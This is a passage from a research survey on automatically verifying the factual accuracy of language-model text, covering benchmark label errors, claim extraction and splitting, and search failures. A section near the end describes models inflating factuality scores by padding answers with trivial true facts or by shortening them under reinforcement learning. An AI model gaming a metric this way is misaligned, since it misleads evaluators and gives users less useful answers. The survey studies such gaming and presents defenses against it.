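Scores may have risen so slowly partly because some of the human labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew claims from 14 benchmarks: the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others with scientific claims or more complex reasoning. They used a language model to remove claims that nobody could check, such as those with an unexplained "this", and then removed claims copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 examples, split about evenly between supported and unsupported.

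Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so they used models to find the suspicious ones:

1. Four large models judged every example and explained their reasoning. In 40% of cases, at least one disagreed with the human label.
2. Three further model judges assessed the reasoning behind each disagreement for completeness, logical coherence and sound inference. An example went forward only if all three approved.
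3. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344 remaining examples, at about four minutes apiece.

They concluded that 117 of the 344 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model had made a mistake in only 68. That means 6.7% of the full 1,749 examples were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. These shares don't carry over directly to the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered and rebalanced the data. They may also be too low, because the procedure couldn't detect a wrong label that all four models agreed with.

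The researchers sorted the ambiguous examples into four main kinds, with 2.5% left over.

| Kind | Share | Document | Claim | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer | The document doesn't give a first name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company calls its offensive tweet a joke and adds that it meant no offence | The company apologized | This may or may not count as an apology |
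| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the consonant [ɲ] in the Araona language | Araona has the Spanish ñ | The reader has to know that the symbols stand for the same sound |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds | The answer depends on how much rounding is acceptable |

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples in a set called GrayFacts and the other 1,590, with corrected labels, in a set called ClearFacts. They scored models by macro F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first of nine models before the cleaning and first again on ClearFacts. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck came second before the cleaning with 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. On ClearFacts, MiniCheck came fifth with 81.2, while o1 rose to second with 85.4.

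The cleaning may have favoured large models. Seo and colleagues corrected a label only if a large model had disagreed with it, so the corrections would tend to help models that reason similarly. They excluded the four models that had judged the examples from the ranking, but similar models could still benefit. The same selection probably explains the strange results on GrayFacts, where o1 scored 9.4, far worse than guessing, and MiniCheck came first with 30.9. GrayFacts included only examples whose original labels a large model had rejected, and it used those original labels for scoring.

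Even so, the wrong labels matter when comparing support models. The top five systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard score within about a point of each other, and Hobbs and Hinson estimate the uncertainty in their own score at about a point either way, not counting any labeling mistakes.

### Worked examples and multi-step claims

Most earlier comparisons gave large models only an instruction. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, which raised the scores of 11 of the 12 general models they tested. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3 on ClearFacts, and o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. Other sets of examples worked about as well in tests on four of the models.

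The examples may not explain all of the improvement, because the instruction changed too. The prompt without examples used SAFE's instruction to accept strongly implied claims, while the prompt with examples told the models to reject a claim if any information was missing from the document. The second instruction seems to have made the models stricter, as o1 accepted 84% of the claims with knowledge ambiguity under the first prompt and 53% under the second.

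MiniCheck did worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning. On Hover, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 74.9, compared with 85.3 for o1 with examples. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, it scored 59.3, compared with 75.1 for o1. The gap was only about three points on the claims from LLM-AggreFact.

Seo and colleagues narrowed the gap with synthetic training data. They took a fact from one Wikipedia article, such as that computers can execute programs, generated a question about it ("What is a computer program?"), and answered the question from another article. After several rounds, they had a model write a claim that depended on the whole chain. Removing some of the articles or altering a detail made the claim unsupported. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the ordinary entailment data used to train an 8-billion-parameter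 model raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

Large models make mistakes too. In the 68 cases where Seo and colleagues agreed with the human label, the most common error, at 47%, was overlooking a small detail. GPT-4o accepted a claim that a racing manager was his father's "youngest son", although the document didn't mention his brothers. Misreading the evidence accounted for another 37%. o3-mini accepted a claim that a camera's click had alerted a lion to "the hunter's presence", interpreting the hunter as the photographer, although the document used the word for the lion. A further 9% were overgeneralizations, as when o3-mini treated a report that a council motion had passed as proof that the vote was unanimous.

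### Filling gaps from memory

A support model is supposed to judge a claim from the evidence alone, but a large language model also retains a great deal of information from training. If a passage about Harrison leaves out his birthplace, the model may still mark the claim that he was born in Liverpool as supported. The claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it, and the same error would let through a false claim that matches information from the model's training.

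A model's memory can also lead it to reject true claims, particularly when the facts have changed. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) used two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, to decide which claims another model should learn. They accepted only 5.9% and 4.0% of lies about known facts, but they also blocked many genuine updates. Letting claims with a reliable source bypass this check more than doubled the number of updates learned. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used invented people and found that false evidence can easily sway judges when they remember nothing to compare it with.

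A prompt can tell the model to use only the document, but it is hard to know whether it does. One way to check is to test the model on plausible claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) does this with court decisions. A quarter of its 3,396 claims are not addressed in the decision, and some of these add a believable detail such as the name of the trial judge.

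Some support models have the opposite problem and rely too much on matching words rather than meaning. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that an invented name can look supported because the passage shares keywords with it. Their method makes small changes to the evidence, such as removing punctuation or the best-matching passage, and treats support as suspect if it disappears after a change. This could penalize true claims that only one passage supports.

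### Numbers and long documents

Models often disagree with people about how much rounding is acceptable. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two models to check claims written from statistical tables, with rounding allowed. Llama 3.3 often labeled a claim false if it contained any rounded number, until the researchers changed the prompt. Most of the claims that Qwen3 labeled false also differed from the data only by rounding.

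A fixed rule for comparing numbers doesn't necessarily help. Hobbs and Hinson included one in their system, and on the LLM-AggreFact test it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Because the benchmark has far more supported claims, each figure is slightly under 0.5% of its group, so the gains and errors roughly cancel out in balanced accuracy. For a user whose text is mostly accurate, the rule would mainly add false alarms. The right tolerance depends on the claim. "Around 198 pounds" leaves room for rounding, but "November 1970" is wrong if the album came out in 1968.

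Longer texts reduce accuracy even for models that can read the whole document. Hobbs and Hinson tested one decision model on its own, and it scored 80% on documents of under 200 words and 75% on those of 800 words or more, though the longer documents came from a different mix of datasets. It did particularly badly on news summaries of several sentences, catching only 21 of the 57 that contained something unsupported. Their full system, which checked the sentences separately, caught 33.

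However, those 57 labels may be unreliable. Seo and colleagues sampled 47 claims labelled unsupported in the same news dataset, and at most 21 kept that label after review.

### Checkers from the same model family

If the model that checks a text comes from the same family as the model that wrote it, the checker may favour that text. It may also have learned the same falsehoods and misread evidence in the same ways, and so miss the errors that models in that family are most likely to make.

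Recent evidence for favouritism is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tried to separate the two by comparing each model's ratings with human ratings of the same answers, then subtracting the average difference for judges from other families. The remaining preference was tiny for all three families tested (at most 0.035 standard deviations) and never statistically significant. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models tend to like text written by models, but it likewise detected no extra preference for their own. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference when models graded answers against a list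 of criteria.

Shared errors look like the more serious problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Over 7,200 judgements, the models tended to accept their own mistakes, and a general preference for their own answers could not fully explain this. The test covered models checking their own answers, so the effect may be weaker when a model checks a different model from the same family. It may also be weaker when the evidence is a document that states the answer plainly, because the checker can rely less on what it learned in training.

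Using a checker from another model family is a sensible precaution, but a model's name doesn't always show its connections to other families. For example, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on text generated by a Llama model, so it may have picked up some of Llama's mistakes.

### A new domain: peer reviews

Scores on LLM-AggreFact may be a poor guide to how well a support model will do on a different kind of text. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluPeer* with reviews of machine-learning papers. They took human-written reviews and had a language model insert errors, such as a wrong number or a comparison that isn't in the paper. The support models had to find the errors by checking each review against the paper. This is difficult because a review mixes facts with opinions, and the relevant evidence may be in a table or an appendix.

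Four off-the-shelf checkers, including entailment models, did little better than guessing. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between verdicts and labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Support model | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Four off-the-shelf checkers | 0.02 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.21 | 0.56 |
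| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on HalluPeer | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Most of the checkers designed for single claims did badly on single sentences as well as on whole reviews, which are an unfair test for them. Retrieval may be partly responsible, because the off-the-shelf checkers were given only passages selected by keyword search. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the reviews with inserted errors, but its precision was 55%, so it also flagged most of the clean ones.

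The trained models had an advantage because they learned from the same kind of artificial error they were tested on. Qwen3-32B inserted these errors, but the trained models did almost as well on errors inserted by Mistral or Llama models, so they had not merely learned to recognize Qwen's style.

Errors are rarer in unaltered reviews. Lin and colleagues found 20 errors in 1,161 such reviews. The trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the model also raised about 250 false alarms. In a separate check of flagged reviews, some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticize it.

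## What goes wrong when a text is split into claims?

A support model can only judge the claim it receives. If the extraction step drops part of a sentence, the support model may give a correct verdict on something the text never claimed. Suppose that the Harrison biography also contained this sentence:

> In January 1971 he was selling more albums than John Lennon, if only American sales count.

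An extractor could damage it in at least four ways.

| What the extractor drops | Claim the verifier receives | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person | He was selling more albums than John Lennon in America in January 1971. | "He" could be any recording artist of the time. |
| The date | George Harrison was selling more albums than John Lennon in America. | A search may bring up lifetime sales. |
| The comparison | George Harrison was selling more albums in America in January 1971. | The claim doesn't say more than whom, or more than when. |
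| The condition | George Harrison was selling more albums than John Lennon in January 1971. | The claim now covers the whole world. |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, measured how often extracted claims are incomplete. They ran SAFE's extractor on two small models' answers to 14 user questions, and four annotators examined the 451 resulting claims. Of these, 12.7% were incomplete. Roughly half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% had lost one side of a comparison. For example, the extractor kept the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears.

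Missing context can make a text look more accurate than it is. Liu and colleagues checked claims from a second set of answers before and after the annotators restored the context by hand. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the claims with restored context. Among those that changed, far fewer were supported afterward and far more were contradicted.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, as SAFE and VeriScore do. But the model that rewrites a claim can also add to it. For example, it might insert the name of a specific album into the sentence about Harrison's album sales. If that is the wrong album, the verifier will find an error that wasn't in the biography.

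Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built an extractor called Claimify that tries to avoid such guesses. It processes each sentence in three steps:

1. A language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, and removes opinions and other uncheckable parts.
2. The model looks for ambiguity, such as an unexplained "they" or a phrase that could attach to two different nouns. If the question and the nearby sentences settle the meaning, it rewrites the sentence. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
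3. The model splits the remaining text into claims and puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. One of the three, DnD, splits and rewrites a sentence with a single prompt. In the table, a claim is "faithful" if it follows from the sentence, its context and the user's question. The next column shows how often the extractor correctly decided whether a sentence contained a factual claim, and the last shows the share of checkable details that its claims covered.

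| Extractor | Claims | Faithful claims | Sentences classified correctly | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 79.0% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 63.7% | 92.2% |

DnD covered the most details, but about 3,000 of its claims went beyond the text. VeriScore rarely added anything, but it missed almost half of the checkable details. SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including those with nothing to check. Claimify best balanced coverage and faithfulness, though GPT-4o also did most of the grading. The researchers checked samples of its grades by hand and agreed with 75 of 80 faithfulness grades and 97% of coverage grades.

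They also tested whether missing context affected the verdict. GPT-4o wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, and SAFE's search and judging steps checked both versions. For instance, "John Smith supports government regulations" became a claim about what he said in a podcast episode on electric vehicles. A search for the short version might find him opposing regulation of something else.

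The two versions got different verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's, 12.5% of SAFE's and 13.0% of DnD's. The differences between extractors are small. Some verdicts may have changed for reasons other than lost meaning, because a longer query brings up different pages and a more detailed claim is harder to confirm.

Liu and colleagues' system, VeriFact, repairs claims after extraction. Three language models check SAFE's claims for missing context, and if any of them finds a problem, a model rewrites the claim. This catches most real problems but also flags many sound claims, which the researchers accept because rewriting a sound claim should leave it correct. That assumption seems optimistic, since each rewrite could add something to the claim.

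VeriFact reduced the share of incomplete claims from 56.7% to 22.5% on answers chosen because SAFE handled them badly. It also covered 87.1% of the facts human annotators had written down, compared with 77.5% for SAFE. GPT-4o judged which claims were incomplete and was also one of VeriFact's three models, which could have favoured VeriFact, but a version without GPT-4o did almost as well, with 26.3% of claims incomplete.

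### The same text with different scores

Even careful extractors can split the same sentence into different numbers of claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators did so for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more claims. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be split until one of the pieces was "California exists".

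In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of claim extractor affects FActScore. They took 6,000 existing biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, and changed only the extractor. Five extractors were prompts for a language model. The sixth used a grammatical parser to find the parts of each sentence and a language model to turn those parts into readable sentences.

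| Extractor | Claims per biography | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse added | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Parser | 33.2 | 24.1% |

The five prompts gave similar averages, even though one produced more than twice as many claims as another. The parser's score was about ten points lower, largely because it made poor claims. For example, it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", a claim that Wikipedia is unlikely to support. Only 86% of the parser's claims followed from their source sentences, compared with at least 94% for every prompt.

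The parser also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 ranked first with all five prompts, scoring 55.9% with FActScore's own prompt. With the parser, it scored 35.6% and fell to third, behind ChatGPT and the 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. A comparison of language models is therefore hard to interpret unless it uses the same extractor throughout, and even then a bad extractor can make the results misleading.

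Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against its original sentence and discarding it if the sentence doesn't support it. This simple filter removes invented claims, but it can't restore anything the extractor left out. It would also keep some incomplete claims. For example, the sentence about Harrison's album sales does establish that "he" was selling more albums than someone.

### When splitting helps the verdict

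Splitting should make checking easier, because a short claim is simpler to judge than a long one. On the other hand, each new claim brings another search and another chance of error. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, express this trade-off as

gain from splitting = *A*(small) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

Here *A*(small) is the support model's accuracy on the pieces and *A*(whole) is its accuracy on the unsplit text. *E* is the combined error from splitting and all the searches, and *e* is the error from a single search.

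Suppose *E* is 15% and *e* is 5%. A weak support model that judges 70% of whole texts and 90% of pieces correctly gains 10 points from splitting (from 0.665 to 0.765). A stronger model that judges 88% of whole texts and 92% of pieces correctly loses about 5 points (from 0.836 to 0.782). These figures are invented. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error terms separately, so their results don't really test the formula, though it explains them.

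The experiments compared checking a whole text at once with splitting it into claims, checking each claim and combining the verdicts. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the combinations tested.

| Support model | Text | Whole | Split by VeriScore | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Single Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Single Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
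| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak support models and harms strong ones. The table supports this only in part, since GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with VeriScore's claims. With only 184 ChatGPT answers, differences of two points could easily be chance. The large losses are more convincing, and the worst came from FActScore's finer splitting.

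In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the length of the text and the number of pieces independently. They joined one to nine single-sentence claims into a passage, then told GPT-4o to split it into an exact number of pieces. For one-sentence passages, F1 fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 with no splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences, which suggests that one claim per sentence is often enough if the only goal is a verdict on the whole passage.

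FActScore's extraction prompt often broke simple facts into redundant or vague pieces, while VeriScore's more often left out context. When a model checked for these errors and redid the split, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore's claims rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

Later studies help explain why the results vary. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Giving every piece the same evidence, retrieved for the original claim, could make verdicts worse. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that unsplit claims with several parts were repeatedly accepted when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

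Splitting also makes checking more expensive. In *MiniCheck*, it multiplied the cost by two to four but made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. It might still be worth the cost to an editor, because a verdict on a whole paragraph doesn't show which fact to correct.

Some newer systems therefore adjust how finely they split a text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to choose the level of detail that suits a particular support model. ElementCheck, from Wang and colleagues, keeps most sentences whole. It maps the connections between people, places and things in a sentence, and checks them separately only if the map is unusually spread out or falls into unconnected parts. It then rewrites and searches again only for connections the first search left unresolved.

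### Misleading texts made of true claims

Splitting a text into claims can hide errors in how the facts fit together. Consider "George Harrison played lead guitar in the Beatles and won an Olympic gold medal for swimming in 1960". Both halves are true of a George Harrison, but the swimmer was an American with the same name. A verifier that searches the web for each half could find good evidence for both. FActScore would probably catch this error, because it takes evidence only from the article about the guitarist.

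Metropolitansky and Larson describe a similar mix-up. An extractor might turn a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies into "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then return a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, and the verifier would correctly label the claim "supported", but based on evidence about the wrong man.

In one test of missing context, which used Google to check claims, the short and full versions of between 7.9% and 9.8% of claims were both rated "supported", even though the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. Not all of these cases involve two people with the same name, and none of the studies here measures how often verifiers miss merged identities.

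A summary can also mislead by changing the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a summary puts Amy going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence, although every event in the summary happened.

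The MontageLie benchmark is built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a fake summary one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. The easiest fakes reversed the order of 80–90% of the pairs of events, and the hardest reversed only 5–15%. Human reviewers checked a sample at each difficulty level and confirmed that at least 96% of the fakes differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the events intact.

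FActScore had an AUC of 0.50 on this benchmark, the same as guessing. Methods that check one sentence at a time scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The best existing method, which showed GPT-4o-mini the source and the whole summary and asked for a rating, reached only 0.64. It scored 0.69 on the easiest fakes and 0.59 on the hardest.

These are models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model reading the whole summary would probably do better. But a better support model wouldn't fix FActScore's failure, because FActScore discards the order of the events before the support model checks any of them.

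Zheng and colleagues propose a score that adds the order back in. Their DoveScore separates events from descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and computes

DoveScore = *α* × *S*(events) × *S*(order) + (1 − *α*) × *S*(descriptions)

Here *α* is the share of facts that are events. *S*(events) and *S*(descriptions) are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and *S*(order) is the share of event pairs that are in the right order. If a summary of the three events puts Amy's outing first, two of the three pairs are reversed. All the events are true, so FActScore gives the summary a perfect 1, while DoveScore gives it 1/3.

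DoveScore's AUC was 0.65, a large improvement on FActScore but barely better than asking the same model about the whole summary. VeriFact instead turns a missing relation into a separate claim, such as one saying that the outing led to the violence. In answers chosen for their extraction problems, this reduced the average number of missing relations per answer from 1.22 to 0.76.

### Raising the score without improving the text

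Six of the Harrison biography's eight claims are supported, so its factual precision is 0.75. Adding six useless sentences, such as "George Harrison was a person" and "George Harrison had a mother", raises precision to 12/14, or 0.86, if the verifier accepts them all. F1@K, with *K* set to 12, rises from 0.60 to 0.92, because the added sentences also count towards recall.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can exploit claim-by-claim scoring by repeating obvious facts. They prompted GPT-3.5 to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and then rephrase it. It wrote that he was a professional player, belonged to a squad and played in a league. Models trained to produce text like this easily scored above 80% for factual precision while conveying almost no information.

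Their remedy, Core, goes between the extractor and the verifier and chooses which claims to count. Its user first lists statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous", or has a model write them. Core then gives each claim a weight:

*w*(claim) = −log *P*(claim | obvious statements)

*P* is a language model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given whichever of those statements makes it most likely. If the model gives a probability of 0.99 that Harrison had a mother, the weight of that claim is 0.01. If it gives a probability of 0.001 that he released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968, the weight is 6.9.

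Core selects the set of claims with the highest total weight. The claims must follow from the original text, and none may imply another, which removes repetition. The choice of weights also prevents a model from raising its score by stating every possible answer. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, an ordinary verifier could accept one of these claims and give a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

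In the experiments, adding trivial or repeated content could raise the ordinary score of a deliberately corrupted biography above that of a clean one, but not when Core was used.

Core still measures precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and its precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute most of the decline to the model using up the facts it knows best. Short answers can also avoid the question. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked why English wasn't the official language of the United States, and the reply said only that the country had no official language at the federal level. The reply got perfect precision but didn't explain why.

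These weaknesses matter more when the score becomes a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to earn higher rewards. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), many earlier studies found that training for factual precision tended to make answers shorter and less detailed. The model can improve its reward without learning any new facts by dropping the claims it is least sure of.

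Rewarding detail discourages short answers, but it also encourages padding, because true statements that nobody asked for can raise the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* therefore uses a reward that combines a factuality score based on VeriScore, the number of supported claims, and a language model's rating of the answer's relevance. The relevance rating should penalize digressions, but it is less effective against obvious or repeated facts about the right subject, which Core was designed to remove.

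In 2026, *Only Say What You Know* used this reward as one of two baselines for its training method. The other baseline checks the answer against retrieved text and gives an all-or-nothing reward. Both baselines penalize the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much the length of its answers can change. Padding doesn't increase an all-or-nothing reward, but every additional claim could make the model lose all of it, so training still favours short answers.

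## What happens when the search finds nothing, or finds the wrong thing?

Even with a clear claim and a good support model, a verifier can reach the wrong verdict if the search misses the evidence. Su and colleagues give two examples from a verifier that searched Wikipedia. In the first, a model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The search returned no passage about Momsen, and the verifier labelled the answer a hallucination. In the second, a model credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton. The search returned nothing about the composer, and the verifier accepted the false answer.

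When a different query found the relevant passages, the verifier judged both claims correctly. One passage confirmed that Momsen played the part, and the other credited the theme to Barry De Vorzon.

Without evidence, the same verifier guessed "false" for one answer and "true" for the other. A user who sees only the verdicts can't tell these guesses from verdicts based on a relevant page.

### How missed evidence causes false alarms

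A verifier can wrongly flag a true claim because the search missed the evidence, or because it misjudged evidence that the search found. Adding the two gives the false-alarm rate:

P(flag | true) = P(miss) × P(flag | no evidence) + P(hit) × P(flag | evidence)

All the probabilities on the right are for true claims, and a "hit" means that the search found evidence that supports the claim.

Suppose the search misses the evidence for 15% of true claims. The verifier flags 90% of claims when it has no evidence and 3% of true claims when it has good evidence. The false-alarm rate is then 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 16%.

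Wrongly flagging true claims does a lot of damage in a text that is mostly accurate. Suppose 5 of the text's 100 claims are false and the verifier catches 90% of them, or 4.5 on average. If it also flags about 15 of the 95 true claims, fewer than a quarter of its flags are right.

A better support model would barely help. Even one that never misjudged good evidence would flag 13.5% of true claims, because it would have no evidence to assess when the search missed it. Halving the share of misses with the existing model would cut the false-alarm rate to 9.5%.

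### Flag, pass or abstain

When the search finds nothing, a verifier can flag the claim, pass it, or abstain by answering "not enough information". The designer chooses which policy it follows. The table shows how each policy would treat the same 100 claims if the search found nothing for 15% of true claims and 15% of false claims, and the verifier caught 90% of false claims when it had evidence.

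| Policy | False claims flagged (of 5) | True claims flagged (of 95) | Share of flags that are right | Claims left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 4.6 | 16.7 | 22% | 0 |
| Pass | 3.8 | 2.4 | 61% | 0 |
| Abstain | 3.8 | 2.4 | 61% | 15 |

VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, which in effect flags them. A verifier that abstains on these claims raises the same flags as one that passes them, but it also gives the user a list of 15 claims that nobody has checked. If a person then judged all 15 correctly, the verifier and the person together would catch 4.6 of the 5 false claims, with only 2.4 false alarms. Su and colleagues instead hand inconclusive claims to an introspective method.

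Assuming equal failure rates makes the "pass" policy look better than it probably is. Searches probably fail more often for false claims, because often no source mentions an invented fact. If the search found nothing for 60% of false claims, the "pass" policy would catch only 1.8 of the 5. About 17 claims would have no evidence, and 3 of those would be false, so a missing source would be a warning sign even though most claims without one would be true.

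How strong a warning it is depends on whether a true claim would have left a trace. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, describe a story that GPT-4 wrote about a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts. No newspaper would report that the eruption didn't happen, but every newspaper would have reported a real one. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that a claim is false by

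P(nothing found | false) / P(nothing found | true)

If a search would miss a real eruption only once in 100 times, this ratio is about 100. For the claim that George Harrison was drinking tea when his album arrived, the ratio is about 1, because a search would find nothing whether or not he was.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which allows a negative answer only if the source is complete for the exact scope of the question. For example, a complete list of Harrison's solo albums could refute the claim that he released one in 1980, but a complete list of Beatles albums could not.

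For ordinary web searches, *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, forbids inferring that a claim is false from a lack of evidence. Its verifier may label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the label is "insufficient". The prompt includes three worked examples of this rule, because a verifier without it tends to treat missing evidence as contradiction and so inflates the share of claims labelled false.

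"Insufficient" can mean that a verifier found no evidence or that it found too little, a distinction made in the title of *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026). A verifier that finds no page about *Wonderwall Music* should probably try another query. If it finds a page that dates the album only to "late 1968", it needs a more detailed source to confirm November.

Models are bad at abstaining. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence. The paper also cites Joren and colleagues, who found that large models tended to answer when they had too little context, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when they had enough.

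Training may be partly responsible. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes that researchers typically train verifiers on claims with complete evidence, so the models never learn to change their verdict when the evidence is missing. Its remedy is to train on each claim with and without the evidence, and to penalize a model that gives the same verdict both times. Some of MiniCheck's training documents lack a crucial sentence, which serves a similar purpose.

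### Queries that miss

In the Momsen case, Wikipedia had the evidence, but the query was only the question "Who plays Cindy Lou Who on the Grinch?" The search matched keywords, so a passage containing few of those words could rank too low to be useful. Adding the model's answer put Momsen's name in the query, and the search found the passage.

Adding the proposed answer to the search query is a sensible default, but it doesn't always work. In Su and colleagues' tests of a language-model verifier, adding the answer raised the AUC in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 5.5 points, and lowered it in the other three, by up to 8.5. One possible reason for the losses is that a wrong answer adds misleading keywords. For example, a search for the composer of the *S.W.A.T.* theme that wrongly includes Michel Legrand's name may bring up pages about Legrand's music instead.

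A verifier that reads only short search snippets will also miss evidence deep in a document, which matters most for claims that depend on a whole scientific paper.

### Obscure and local subjects

Yao and colleagues tested whether a search improves verdicts on invented news. They had the models GPT-4o and GLM write 92 stories from prompts that contained errors. One prompt gave the wrong date for Aryna Sabalenka's victory at the 2024 Australian Open. The researchers extracted the claims by hand, rewrote each one to make sense on its own, and checked them against news databases, government records and other sources.

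GPT-4o judged 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five Google results per claim. With the search, the share of claims it couldn't assess fell from 45% to 16%, but the share of wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. The results differed greatly between true and false claims.

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, from memory | True claims, with search | False claims, from memory | False claims, with search |
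|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Searching greatly improved the results for false claims but worsened those for true claims in every row of the table. Yao and colleagues attributed 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant search results, 10 to a lack of search results and 27 to bad reasoning.

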